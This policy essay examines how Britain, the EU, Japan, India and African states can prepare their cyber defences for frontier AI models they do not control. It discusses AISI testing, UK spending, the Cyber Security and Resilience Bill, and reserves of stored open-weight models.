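Britain has strong AI researchers but no frontier laboratory of its own, because Google's parent company owns DeepMind, which was founded in London. The British government has paid to learn early what other countries' models can do. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) put the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) technical staff at over a hundred. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That puts AISI's budget at about $80 million a year, much less than the cost of training one frontier model.

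Developers give AISI access to models before launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. They also let it switch off protections that ordinary customers cannot, as the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms for the December tests. British law does not oblige them to do either, so they could stop, though they presumably value expert testing and good relations with a government.

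Early knowledge of what a model can do helps a hospital only if someone shares it with the hospital. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. By then, GPT-6 Astra, which passed the same test, had been on sale for almost three months. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable because the test network took months to build. The public versions also had safeguards. But most British organisations learned nothing from AISI's early access until customers already had the models.

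The system worked faster in April, when the minister Liz Kendall published an open letter to business leaders on the 15th, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she told them AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. She asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly themselves, rehearse their response to an attack, consider insurance and use existing schemes such as Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security. The letter gave firms an early and specific warning but could not require them to act on it.

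### What Britain funds and requires

On 12 October the British government announced measures that went a little further. The most concrete was a promise to extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government cannot show how serious these vulnerabilities were unless it publishes its own list of flaws and fixes. The pilots do at least include repairs, which have been the slow part of Glasswing.

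Most of the other October measures committed officials only to further planning. Officials would "explore" stronger rules for AI risks to hospitals and utilities, consider how to collect reports of near misses, and work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. They also promised to support AI verification, meaning ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. But he has no way to stop a release in San Francisco, and he conceded in his speech that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

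The binding duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for neglecting security.

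Britain pursues growth at the same time, and spends more on it:

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Last Spending Review and latest Budget | £200 million and £500 million | Test frontier AI, build AI cyber defences, protect schools, hospitals and councils |
| Public computing | £2 billion | Expand capacity twentyfold by 2030 |
| Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Invest in British AI firms |
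| AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | Includes a £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030 |

The programmes cover different years and may overlap, so adding their funding together gives only a rough total. But public computing alone gets nearly three times as much as the testing and defence programmes. If the whole £500 million from the Budget went to Britain's roughly 32,000 schools and none to hospitals, each school would get about £16,000.

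Britain's spending on computing will not give it a frontier lead. By January 2026 its public AI capacity had grown to about 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the machines achieved 40% of that in practice and ran nothing else, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 138 days. It would take longer in reality, because such totals usually assume less precise arithmetic than training needs. Leading developers use far larger machines. Because Britain has no dangerous model to hold back, its growth policy conflicts less directly with defence than America's does. Growth and defence still compete for money and engineers, although the new computers could also run defensive models if Britain lost access to foreign ones.

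### What Britain has said since the tests

AISI shared the December results with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publication, so his statement to MPs on 30 November already took them into account. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had left millions of people unable to use many of its online benefit services for days, also added to the urgency. Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not yet established the cause or who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* also quotes him as saying that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

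He set up a cabinet committee on AI and ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December, which ministers had said in April was coming soon. The Bill would not automatically cover the department that had just been attacked. The government will add only a commitment to review whether its own services should follow the new rules.

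The NCSC gave the most detailed official response after publication. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if nobody could patch or monitor them (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). TRT Haber reports that the agency also considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Haigh admitted that none of this advice was new. It suits a bank, but a hospital that runs a scanner from an unpatchable computer may have to choose between risking an attack and cancelling appointments.

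Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra in 2027, so the compact will probably come too late to affect this generation of models. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise could help other countries sooner, because most of them have no comparable testing body.

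### The European Union, Japan, India and Africa

The European Union has some access to the strongest models. Gorsky lists ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and NATO among the institutions that later joined the Mythos programme. ENISA can therefore check shared European software without each member state negotiating its own access. But the June directive covered all foreign organisations, including those on Anthropic's list. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

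The EU has more legal power over AI developers than the UK has. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed by more than a year a separate set of duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, which helps European firms launch products sooner. The delay probably weakens defence against hackers only slightly, though the postponed duties include making such systems resistant to attack. European regulators can keep unsafe models off the market, but they have no power to make the US government permit the sale of models that Europe would find useful.

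The EU also wants to raise €200 billion for AI through its InvestAI programme. The plan includes four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000. But one gigafactory would still be a large reserve for defence, since it could run more than 1,500 copies of Kimi K3 at once, at 64 chips per copy. Electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in America, and the chips would be imported, but a government cannot be cut off overnight from chips it already has.

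Japan funds some domestic models and computers as a fallback while still relying on international suppliers. India focuses on putting AI to use. Its government supports models such as Sarvam, which work in Indian languages and serve health and education. The country also has a supercomputer with American chips and Emirati funding. These policies help people whom American developers neglect, but a model that handles Tamil well may not be able to find flaws in a bank's software.

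Gorsky describes a harder case in Africa, where no government, operator or university was in the Mythos programme. Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023, or about one for every 27,000 people, compared with one for every 700 in the United States. African countries also depend on Chinese companies for much of their telecoms equipment, which may make American firms and officials less willing to grant them access. Because these countries cannot build their own capacity in time, Gorsky recommends that they join existing networks that share information about attacks, adopt safety rules that others have written, and negotiate with developers. Britain's offer to share AISI's work would fit that approach.

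### Six layers of protection

Woodward and Rogoyski think dependent states should stop treating sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks. They want several protections that fail in different ways:

1. Governments negotiate guarantees of access, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.
2. They run models for government and critical infrastructure on computers under their own control.
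3. They keep downloaded open-weight models as a reserve.
4. Small countries pool computing capacity.
5. They train people to test, adapt and operate models.
6. They keep paying for basic security, such as patches and tested backups.

They estimate that the second layer costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing and training cost tens of millions a year, and adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million.

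Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use a more demanding standard, the share of a country's AI computing power and frontier models that comes from its own resources. They compare dependence to flying fighter aircraft from a borrowed airfield, which the owner can close. The comparison fits closed models on American servers. But a Chinese open-weight model on a British computer would count as foreign by their measure, even though nobody abroad could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski's approach is more useful for judging whether a country could withstand a loss of access.

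### Losing access overnight

If Washington ordered every American developer to stop serving foreigners, a British security company that uses a closed American model to check hospital software would lose access to it.

A guarantee might help, but mainly if it exempts defenders. A promise of 30 days' notice is likely to fail in the kind of emergency that leads to such an order. In June, Washington restored Mythos 5 first to approved American organisations, so it can exempt chosen users. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies use their own strengths in negotiations. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines needed to produce advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that promises may not be enough. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signals, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

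A second American supplier would have helped in June, when the directive named only Anthropic, but it would not help if an order covered all American firms. A Chinese service would still work, but few British hospitals would want to send it details of their security weaknesses. So the security company needs a model whose weights it has already downloaded, and the chips to run it.

Those chips are affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a large cluster implies a cost of about $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the equipment around it. At that price, the 64 chips for one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy enough for 31 to 52 copies, not counting running costs and staff.

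The reserve would be several months behind the best closed models on hacking, but it should still manage much of the routine work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. Assume again that defenders with the best models repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, that the reserve halves their speed, and that without AI they repair nothing:

| Length of the loss | Still vulnerable with full access | With the reserve | With no AI |
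|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days, as with Fable 5 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 120 days | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The last column is too pessimistic, since engineers patched software long before AI. But the reserve matters more when a state loses access for a long time than when it loses access briefly. If the loss lasted much longer, the stored model would fall further behind, unless somebody published a better one.

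The reserve also has political weaknesses. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the US government to preserve access with proportionate safeguards, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Beijing could also tell its firms to stop publishing. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing weights locally in advance. Operators also have to practise switching models and limit what the new one can access. Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, which is dangerous inside a hospital network.

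Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier crises that middle powers are stronger together, and ten countries can share experts and tests. Sharing a reserve of chips would help them less, because an American order would cut off all ten at once. If the reserve were large enough for only two of them, they would have to agree on whose hospitals could use it first, or else buy almost as many chips as if each country had its own reserve.

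### Models or patches

An obvious objection to sovereign models is that they cost too much and take money from patching, and this is a strong argument against training frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. A country that spent $1 billion in the first year and kept pace would spend $2.4 billion in the second and nearly $5.8 billion in the third. That is more than $9 billion in total, and the country might still be behind. A cheaper model that matched last year's frontier would face competition from free open-weight models.

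Many recent break-ins used old weaknesses, and in November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* statement blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Woodward and Rogoyski agree with much of the objection and think a pound spent on basic security almost certainly protects critical infrastructure better today than a pound spent on training a model.

They reply that a reserve does not require training a model. At the prices above, the chips for ten copies of Kimi K3 would cost about $19 million to $32 million. For $25 million, a country could instead pay 250 technicians $100,000 each for a year, and one whose hospitals still use default passwords should hire the technicians first. Britain's £700 million for testing and defence is enough for both a small reserve and a lot of patching. A poorer country could begin by storing the model's weights, which costs almost nothing, and arranging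 in advance to rent chips from a data centre at home or in a country it trusts.
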